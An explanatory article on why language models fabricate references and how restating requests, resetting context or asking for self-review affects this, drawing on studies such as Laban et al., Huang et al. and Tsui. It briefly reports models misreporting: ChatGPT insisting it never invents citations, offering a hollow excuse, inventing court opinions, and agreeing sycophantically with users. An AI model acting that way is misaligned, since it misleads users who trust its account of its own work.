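# Resetting context and restructuring prompts to reduce fabricated answers from language models

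## What a persistent fabrication is and what a user can do about it

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their replies sometimes contain false statements or references to works that don't exist, written as confidently as the rest. Researchers usually call this hallucination. When the user objects, the next reply can contain another false statement, and this may continue for several rounds. To stop it, users and researchers have tried methods such as repeating the instructions, asking the model to check its work, starting a new conversation, and giving the model documents to work from.

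Suppose a nursing student asks a chat service for three peer-reviewed papers, published since 2015, on whether short naps reduce medication errors among nurses on night shift. The reply lists three, each with authors, journal, year and DOI (an article's permanent identifier). She finds two of them in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, but can't find the third anywhere, so she replies that it does not exist. The next reply opens with an apology and offers a replacement with new authors and a new title, in a journal she knows, but that paper does not exist either.

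False references like the imaginary student's first one are common. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. The models included some small and old ones; for the five first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. None of the models could search the web, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even models with real search results fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. Both studies measured the answer to a single request, so we can't use them to predict how the student's second request was likely to go.

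### What the model reads

Within a session, the model keeps no separate record of the conversation. Each time the student sends a message, the chat software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and the model predicts how the text continues. This input is called the context. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator of the service), the user's messages, the model's replies, and any documents or search results.

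Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that the interface is stateless and that they must send the full history each time. OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless" in its developer guide. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but the model still reads the earlier turns. OpenAI still counts those turns as input and bills for them.

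By the student's third message, the model's input therefore includes the first invented paper, her objection, the apology and the second invented paper. Only her objection marks any of this as false, and it covers only the first paper. The input can also include earlier replies that the model didn't write. Anthropic lets developers insert "synthetic assistant messages", which are replies composed by someone else, and with some models a developer can also write the opening words of the next reply. One of its examples asks for the Latin for "ant" and gives three options. The developer has already started the reply with "The answer is (", and the model adds the letter C. Researchers can use the same feature to plant a false reply in a conversation and see what the model writes next.

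Prediction also explains why false references look real. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out that a model produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. A typical reference has a surname from the right field, a journal that publishes on the topic and a DOI in the right format, and a model can produce all of these even when no such paper exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) lists the recurring patterns: a real venue paired with a title it never published, real-sounding surnames from the field recombined into a new author list, a missing or invalid identifier, and a title that nearly paraphrases a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that a false citation looks just as well supported as a true one to anyone who does not look it up.

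### Fabricated, outdated, misread or miscalculated

A fabricated answer is a specific statement, reference or detail that the model presents as fact but is false or has no source. The term is narrower than "hallucination", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In *ChatGPT* (2023), Emsley, a journal editor, objected to the medical metaphor and preferred "fabrications and falsifications".

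Other errors can look like fabrications but need different treatment. An outdated fact, for example, was once true, and a newer source will correct it. Davis (2023), in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, shows how easily a chat can blur the difference. He asked ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, and it cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that had supposedly found 9% more citations for tweeted articles. Davis, who knew this literature, searched for about 20 minutes, wrote to an editor at *Science*, and found no such study. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT withdrew the claim and apologised. When he asked what had caused the error, it attributed the error to training data that stopped in 2021. Davis rightly found this explanation hollow, because no older data had contained the study either.

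A misread instruction is also different from a fabrication. If the nursing student asks for papers since 2015 and receives a real one from 2009, the reference is sound but the model has not followed the request. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) relays a distinction that covers this case, between factuality errors, which conflict with what one can verify about the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the instructions or documents the user supplied. A reasoning slip is an error in the working. A reader of Davis's post asked ChatGPT for the probability that two fair coins land on the same side and got 25%, when the correct answer is 50%. The question contained everything needed to correct that answer, whereas nothing in the student's conversation would let her or the model work out whether a paper on naps exists.

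A reference can be partly fabricated. Topaz and colleagues found many references that named a real paper, with an identifier that led to it, but got the authors wrong. The author list was correct in only 51.7% of those they could assess. Typically the first author was right and the co-authors were invented. Topaz and colleagues count such references as verifiable and use "fabricated" only for titles that match nothing. The definition used here also covers invented co-authors, so the student may still have plenty to correct even when a table shows a low rate of "fabricated" references.

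### When one fabrication becomes a pattern

A fabrication is persistent when it remains after the user tries to get rid of it, or when another replaces it. The model may stand by the claim. Another reader of Davis's post had checked several papers that ChatGPT cited, found that they did not exist, and asked whether it had made them up. ChatGPT replied that it never does so. In carryover, a later reply repeats the false statement or treats it as true. In other conversations the model builds on the false statement, which researchers call snowballing when the additions are also false. The best-known example is an American lawsuit, Mata v. Avianca. According to Willison's reconstruction in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, a lawyer's brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and when the court asked for copies of the opinions, ChatGPT supplied text for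 those as well. The nursing student encountered another form, in which the model gives up the false reference at once and produces a new one.

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students open-ended questions in the autumn of 2025. Of 87 comments on the problems students had met, nearly a quarter concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Some students described a model stuck in a wrong answer. One wrote that it "gave me an incorrect answer and kept digging deeper", and another described a model that suggested a series of failed fixes, then returned to the first and repeated the cycle. Others complained that the model apologised and agreed with whatever they proposed, right or wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that an apology followed by a changed answer looks the same whether or not the new answer is better.

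These are student reports from one programme at one university. The survey collected examples of hallucination, so it can't show how often fabrications persist, and students mainly notice the errors they can check. Some of the loops they describe involve code that would not run, which may have little to do with invented facts.

Two false references in a row do not prove that the first led to the second. If a model fabricates in 35% of its responses, two independent attempts will both fail about 12% of the time. A topic on which the model has already failed once is probably hard, which raises that figure. To separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the question, one needs to know how the same model answers the same question with no misleading conversation before it. Whether earlier false text makes later false text more likely is disputed.

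### What the student can send next

She has four broad options, and they differ mainly in what the model will have in front of it when it tries again.

She can stay in the conversation and repeat her requirements (restatement): "That paper does not exist either. I need peer-reviewed papers published since 2015 on naps and medication errors among night-shift nurses. Do not invent references. If you know of none, say so." The false references remain in the context, followed by a firmer instruction.

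The user can ask for self-correction, in which the model reviews its own answer without outside information: "Check the authors, title, journal, year and DOI of every reference you have given me. Remove any that you cannot confirm." The old context is still in place, and the model has nothing new to check against.

A context reset removes the earlier conversation. She opens a new chat and puts her whole request into one prompt, a step known as consolidation: "List up to three peer-reviewed papers, published since 2015, on whether short naps reduce medication errors among nurses on night shift. Give authors, title, journal, year and DOI. If you know of none, say so." The false papers are no longer in the context, and neither are the two good ones unless she copies them in. Typing "Ignore everything above and start again" into the old chat is only a verbal reset, because the earlier text stays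 in the context.

Or she can supply evidence. She searches PubMed, pastes in the results and writes: "Using only the records below, tell me which papers address my question. If none does, say so." Turning on the service's web search has a similar purpose, but the software then chooses the records.

Three of these messages explicitly allow the model to give no answer, and the fourth allows it to delete whatever it cannot confirm. That may be good advice, but it makes it harder to tell whether a remedy has worked.

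### Counting what changes

The most direct measure of success is the share of answers that contain a fabrication. To find it for references, someone has to look each one up. Many experiments use questions with known answers and report accuracy, the share that the model answers correctly. The abstention rate is the share of questions that get a refusal or an "I don't know" instead of an answer. SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*.

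Multiple-choice experiments can detect effects that don't show in the model's answer. The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, so researchers can compare the probability of a wrong option with and without a misleading conversation beforehand. If that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while the right option stays ahead at 0.60, the conversation has had an effect, even though the user would see no difference. This makes the test sensitive, but it is quite different from the student's problem because the experimenters wrote the wrong option and the model only had to favour it.

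Refusals cause the most confusion. Imagine a remedy tried on 100 questions, with these results:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Fabricated answers | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals | 0 | 30 |
| Fabricated, as a share of answers given | 40% | 29% |

Fabrications have halved, but correct answers have also fallen, so reporting only the first result would be truthful but incomplete. If no question moved between correct and fabricated, the model has stopped answering 20 questions that it used to get wrong and 10 that it used to get right. That is better than refusing 30 questions at random, which would on average have removed 12 fabrications and 18 correct answers. The model has become more selective about when to answer, but it has learned nothing new about the subject.

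Whether the remedy is worth using depends on how much harm an error does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) discusses a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error. Under this rule, the score is 60 − 40*L* before the remedy and 50 − 20*L* after it. The two are equal at *L* = 0.5, so the remedy is worthwhile if a false answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. A false answer surely does that much harm to someone who, like Davis, spends 20 minutes looking for a study that never existed.

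Real results show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. Their published scores imply that GPT-5's errors fell from 44% to 14% and its correct answers from 49% to 42%, while abstentions rose from 7% to 44%. By the same arithmetic, the change is worthwhile once *L* exceeds about 0.23. Scoring by accuracy alone would have counted it as a loss, and Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring is one reason models keep guessing.

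The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, fabricated 13.0% of the time.

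## Restating the constraints in the same conversation

The nursing student has good reasons to stay in her chat. A firmer instruction takes one message and keeps the two real papers, her question and any details she has added in the context. If the new reply is no better, she can still start again. Her first request may also have been part of the problem. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* compared several ways of prompting five open models. The hallucination rate was 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The models are old now (they include LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B), but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

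But the two false references also stay in the context, so we need to know how much an instruction can lower the rate of fabrication, and how much of that effect remains when the context already contains bad answers.

### A warning before the first answer

A medical study provides good evidence that a short instruction can help. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers gave every case to six models three times, once with default settings, once with a cautionary prompt, and once with the temperature at zero, which makes a model nearly always pick the most probable next word. They counted a hallucination whenever one of the 5,400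 outputs elaborated on the invented detail.

The cautionary prompt lowered the average hallucination rate across the six models by a third, from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best performer, the rate fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. Medical Economics (2025) reports that rates under default settings ranged from 50% to 82.7%, with Distilled-DeepSeek the highest. It describes the prompt as a one-line caution, and Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a built-in warning.

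Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement, so elaborating on the invented tests was probably the models' most likely reply to many of these cases. If random word choice had caused the errors, reducing the randomness should have reduced them.

However, the caution was in the prompt from the start, so the experiment shows that a warning can prevent a fabrication. It did not test whether the same warning would help a model recover after fabricating something. The false detail also came from the user, whereas the student's false papers came from the model. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have scored well. Finding out whether the caution also made the models reject genuine tests and symptoms would require cases without a false detail.

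*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to GPT-5. According to OwnYourAI's *New model, old risks*, a vendor's summary of the paper, GPT-5 hallucinated 65% of the time without the mitigating warning and 7.67% with it. A vendor's summary is weak support for such a large drop. If it is right, GPT-5 hallucinated no less often than GPT-4o by default, but the warning helped it much more.

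### Putting a price on errors

The instruction "Do not invent references" doesn't specify how sure the model should be before it names one. In the paper quoted earlier for its definition of hallucination, OpenAI proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold,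 but by its own formula a penalty of 2 belongs to *t* = 2/3. Anyone who copies the instruction should use 3.)

The penalty corresponds to *L* in the scoring rule above, so a user can also start from the harm and calculate the threshold as *L*/(1 + *L*). If a false reference harms the student three times as much as a real one helps her, her threshold is 3/4.

Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would lose correct answers. If it is 60% confident on each of 100 questions and would get 60 right, a threshold of 0.75 makes it abstain on all of them, which removes 40 false answers and 60 correct ones. Abstaining scores better under the scoring rule, since answering would have earned 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 points. But a user who only wants leads and intends to check every one may prefer to have the 60 correct answers.

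OpenAI proposed the instruction for benchmarks, but chat answers aren't scored. In a chat, the instruction can work only if the model can estimate its own confidence and act on the estimate, an ability OpenAI calls behavioural calibration. OpenAI says existing models may or may not have this ability. The SimpleQA experiment described earlier did not rely on it, because the models abstained whenever their two answers disagreed.

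A milder instruction can fail completely. In an example from the OpenAI paper, a prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a date only "if you know". In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. One question put to one model proves little, but the student relies on a similar instruction when she writes "If you know of none, say so."

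### Constraints that backfire

An annoyed user may add a different kind of constraint, such as "Just give me the reference, no explanations." That could lead to more fabricated answers. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, tested the effect of such demands in its Phare benchmark. According to *Phare* (2025), the researchers collected texts in English, French and Spanish, asked models questions about facts in them, and varied the instructions in the system prompt, some of which asked for an answer "in a few words". Three language models judged each reply by majority vote.

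Most models became less reliable when the instructions emphasised brevity, according to the Giskard post that DIGIT quotes. CCStartup reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for what Giskard calls hallucination resistance fell from 84% to 64% with short-answer instructions, and GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 63%.

ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations* relays Giskard's explanation that a good refutation often needs room. If a user asks who wrote a study that does not exist, a model can give two surnames in a few words but can hardly explain what is wrong with the question. The Decoder reports that Giskard also found more hallucination when users phrased their prompts in an overly confident tone. "There are definitely trials on this, so just name one" both demands a short answer and sounds overly confident. A restatement should therefore leave the model space to reject the request,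 and it should not assume that the papers exist.

### The same task in one message or in several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when requirements build up over a conversation and the user then repeats them, which none of the tests of instructions above did. They cut complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the divided version, the user first says only that Josh has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in separate messages.

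The study covered six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions for each. The models had to write Python functions, database queries and calls to other software, solve elementary maths problems, caption tables, and summarise about 20 documents with citations. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini usually played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next. The main experiment used the first three conditions below, with ten runs per instruction, and produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. A smaller experiment added the two forms of restatement.

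| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message |
| CONCAT | All the pieces as bullet points in one message |
| SHARDED | One new piece at a time, over several messages |
| RECAP | The same as SHARDED, then a final message that repeats every piece |
| SNOWBALL | One new piece at a time, with all the earlier pieces repeated in each message |

Despite its name, SNOWBALL has nothing to do with the snowballing of false statements.

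On average, the models' SHARDED scores were 61% of their FULL scores. Their CONCAT scores were 95.1% of FULL, so the rewording explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from the original instruction, 86.5% of the time from the bulleted prompt and 46% of the time when the requirements came in pieces. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as the others'. The models did worse in SHARDED even though the scoring favoured it, since they could make an attempt after each message and only the best one counted.

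Laban and colleagues measure aptitude and unreliability separately, because a user can't tell from an average score whether it is worth trying again. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores over repeated runs, roughly what the model achieves in a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or the gap between a good run and a bad one.

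Their appendix gives an example in which a model averages 60% on ten instructions, each run ten times. If the model always solves six of the instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0, and running a failed conversation again would be pointless. The average is also 60% if the model solves three of the instructions in six runs out of ten, another six in seven runs out of ten, and the last one never (3 × 6 + 6 × 7 = 60 successes in 100 runs). For nine of the ten instructions, a good run then scores 100 and a bad run scores 0, so aptitude and unreliability are both 90. On any of those nine, a user whose first conversation failed has a better than even chance of success with a new one.

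Between FULL and SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. The models kept much of their ability, but whether they showed it depended on how the particular conversation had gone.

Few people reveal a request one detail at a time, and Laban and colleagues accept that their simulation is artificial. They also split 31 of the more complex instructions into varying numbers of pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability on these rose from 19 points when the whole instruction came in one message to 49 points when it was split across two.

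The simulated conversations suggest that this happens because models answer too early. On the maths and code tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth averaged 30.9, against 64.4 when the first attempt came in the final fifth. An early attempt has to fill gaps in the request with guesses, and the model then tends to build on them even after the user supplies the real requirements. Correct programs from SHARDED conversations were 27% longer than those from FULL ones. These results are observational, since nobody assigned the models to answer early or late. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand.

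Longer replies also tended to score lower on five of the six tasks. This result and the apparently conflicting one in *Phare* can both be true. A tight word limit does harm when the right reply has to correct the user, but a long reply to an incomplete request has room for more assumptions, all of which stay in the context.

### How much repetition recovers

One reason restating a requirement may help is that it moves the requirement to the end of the conversation. In the summarisation task, the user added documents in each message, and the models favoured documents from the beginning and end of the conversation. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of citations went to documents from that message, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. A requirement that the user mentions halfway through may likewise have little influence.

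RECAP is a direct test. After the last piece, the user tells the model that its previous solutions were wrong, lists all the requirements and asks it to try once more, much as the student does. Laban and colleagues ran this and SNOWBALL with two models on four of the tasks (code, databases, maths and calls to other software). The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
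|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Restating the requirements helps. RECAP recovers about half of what GPT-4o lost between FULL and SHARDED (17.5 of 33.9 points) and 44% of what GPT-4o-mini lost. But GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower with RECAP than with CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, although the final message lists the same requirements. The main difference is the conversation that comes before that message in RECAP. If anything, the comparison favors RECAP, because the model gets several attempts there and only one in CONCAT.

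SNOWBALL recovers less of the loss than RECAP does. Laban and colleagues put the figure at 15–20%, although their scores work out to 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. They consider SNOWBALL the more realistic test because software cannot know in advance which message in a real conversation will be the last, so it cannot know when to insert a recap. A person who has just read a bad answer does know when to recap, so RECAP is the better guide to what a user can gain by restating everything.

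A general hint helped much less. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not supply all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score in SHARDED rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. The score for code rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but the score for calls to other software fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability only when the whole request came at once. With the original instruction in one message, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points at a temperature of 1 to 2.8 points at zero. In SHARDED conversations, unreliability stayed at around 30 points for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Some variation remains at zero temperature, and Laban and colleagues argue that a tiny difference in an early reply can grow as later messages respond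 to it.

### From task scores to false references

All these scores measure task performance, not how often a model fabricates. A database query can fail because the model forgot a requirement, without any invented fact. The study's closest measure of fabrication is the share of citations that point to documents the user had not supplied. According to the published percentages, these made up roughly 3–5% of all citations at every stage from the first message to the eighth. On this measure, fabrication did not clearly increase as the conversation grew, even though most models scored much lower on summarisation than they did when given all the documents in one message.

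The student's request also has a different structure. Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translation, in which each message added two more sentences of a document, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole text at once. They suggest that models get lost mainly when each new piece of information changes the entire answer. A list of references is closer to the translation task, because a false third entry can be replaced without changing the first two. The student also stated all her requirements in her first message. The 39% drop is therefore a poor guide to how well she would do if she stays in the chat.

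Laban and colleagues nevertheless advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather all their requirements into a single instruction and start a new conversation with it. Typing "ignore everything above" in the old one doesn't work as well, since verbal resets have produced weak results. To save work, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting its reply into the new chat. The bullet points in CONCAT came from the original instructions, so they contained none of the model's earlier mistakes. But a summary that the model writes after inventing two papers could include one of them, so the student should read it before she pastes it.

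## Asking the model to check and revise its own answer

The student could also ask the model to check its own answer, in the hope that it can recognise an error more easily than it can avoid one. Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to solve. For example, making 24 from four given numbers with basic arithmetic can take a while, but anyone can check a proposed solution in seconds.

### Feedback and revision in a loop

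Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, made an influential early case for self-correction. They used a single model to write, criticise and rewrite, with no further training:

1. The model receives the task and writes a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback on it. The prompt contains examples of good feedback, which point to a specific phrase and propose a specific change.
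3. The model receives the task, every earlier draft and all the feedback, and writes a new draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback meets a stopping condition, with a maximum of four rounds.

Madaan and colleagues kept the old drafts in the prompt so the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. In the student's case, this would keep the invented papers in the context.

"Self-Refine" tested a loop in which a model gives feedback on its own answer and then revises it. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and its score for writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45. Most of the improvement came in the first round or two. Specific feedback worked better than general feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text,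 it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback.

None of the seven tasks measured fabrication. The closest was elementary maths, where an answer is either right or wrong, and the loop added at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was "everything looks good". When an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points. So the models could fix some of their wrong answers but could not identify them on their own.

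### Where the early gains came from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why several early studies had reported success. In some, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. A correct answer could then never turn into a wrong one, and only the wrong answers got another try. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. Without it, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for up to two rounds. The figures below are percentages of correct answers:

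| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2 | Maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2 | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

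GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 maths problems and 1,221 multiple-choice common-sense questions. The other models answered random samples of 200, so a difference of a point or two in their scores means little. A third test is closer to the student's problem, because the models had to answer factual questions from memory. GPT-4 got 49% right at first, 49% after one review and 43% after two, but this test had only 100 questions.

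A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look better than it is. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that some of the first-draft prompts in *Self-Refine* contained examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts had proper instructions. Huang and colleagues reran the task of writing a sentence from given concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1. If the student left something out of her original request, adding it would probably help more than asking for a review.

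Reviewing also takes extra calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate new answers. Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with a simple majority vote among independent answers. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 got 76.7% right with one answer. With nine responses in total, debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%.

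### How a right answer turns wrong

Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the question, but it changes the context and therefore the prediction. Huang and colleagues argue that if the first prompt was good, the first answer is already close to the best the model can give, so additional text is as likely to lead the model away from that answer as to improve it. In the common-sense test, the wrong options often looked relevant to the question, so a model asked to find problems with its answer may switch to one of them.

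GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell by 37.7 points, from 75.8%, after one review. It must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. On the maths problems, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds, and its changes more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one.

A model that is usually right has more right answers for a review to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If a share *a* of its answers is right, and a review spoils a proportion *s* of the right answers and repairs a proportion *r* of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*. This is higher than *a* only if *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). GPT-4 initially got 95.5% of the maths problems right, so a review would raise its accuracy only if it repaired wrong answers at more than 21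 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones (0.955/0.045 ≈ 21.2). If the review spoiled 1% of the right answers, it would have to repair about 21.2% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

The wording of the request matters too. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", its maths accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. When they told it to decide whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems, its common-sense accuracy fell from 84.0% to 74.5% after one round, then rose to 81.0%. Llama-2's accuracy on the same common-sense questions fell from 64% to 24% even with the first, neutral prompt.

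A user's doubt may add social pressure. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with the user rather than challenge them. If the student asks whether all three papers really exist, the model may withdraw a real one along with the false one. Neither the original list nor a retraction proves whether a paper exists.

### Answers that a model can check

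Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024 to find out when self-correction works. They found no convincing case of a model improving its best first answer through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, such as the result of running a program. It also worked when researchers had trained models specifically to give feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples. Models could usually revise an answer once they had a reliable account of what was wrong with it, so the main difficulty was getting that feedback.

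Self-correction suits tasks whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians who were born in New York. A model may list someone by mistake but still answer correctly when asked the easier question of where that person was born.

A list of references can also be checked one item at a time, but this makes checking easier only if the model's training data included information about each item. A politician's birthplace may appear in that data many times, and an obscure nursing paper once or never. There is nothing to recall about an invented paper, so the best possible result of the check is "I don't know this paper", and a model that has just generated a confident reference may not give that answer.

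These studies used models that are now several generations old. Developers have since trained models, usually called reasoning models, to write out long chains of reasoning and revise them before answering. This raises the question of whether the earlier models lacked the knowledge to correct themselves or had it and failed to use it.

### The same error under two names

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed an experiment to separate these two possibilities. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3," using a feature that lets developers write the beginning of a reply. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The conditions differ only in whether the chat format assigns the error to the model or to the user. Tsui records whether the model goes on to reach the correct answer.

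If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it must have the necessary knowledge. Tsui therefore computes what he calls the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message),

and sets it to zero if the model corrects none of the errors in the user's message. On a set of maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of the errors in the user's message and 65.5% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%.

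Tsui tested 14 open models without long reasoning, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions such as the one above. The second has 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and the third has 448 harder problems with genuine errors from earlier language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the results, and Tsui checked 100 samples from each set by hand. The average percentages of correct final answers were:

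| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models, which means that they corrected roughly a third as many errors in their own replies as in the user's messages, not that they missed 64.5% of errors. The averages in the table give a blind spot of about 45% for trivial questions, 79% for school maths and 68% for harder maths. Tsui found a similar average, 62.8%, when four of the models tracked shuffled objects and solved logic puzzles.

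The last column shows what happened when Tsui placed the word "Wait" directly after the error in the model's reply and let the model go on writing. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently already had the ability to correct many of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui put "Wait" inside the model's own unfinished reply, so the result may not hold if the student types it in a new message. The benchmark also contained only wrong answers, so the experiment didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one. The common-sense results above suggest that this could be a serious problem.

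### Training and the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training examples. People who write example answers for training usually supply a polished reply, without a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training collections. The typical example had none in the collections for ordinary chat models, but 30 in one large collection of reasoning-model output and 170 in another. He then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model got better at correcting maths errors even though few of the examples involved maths.

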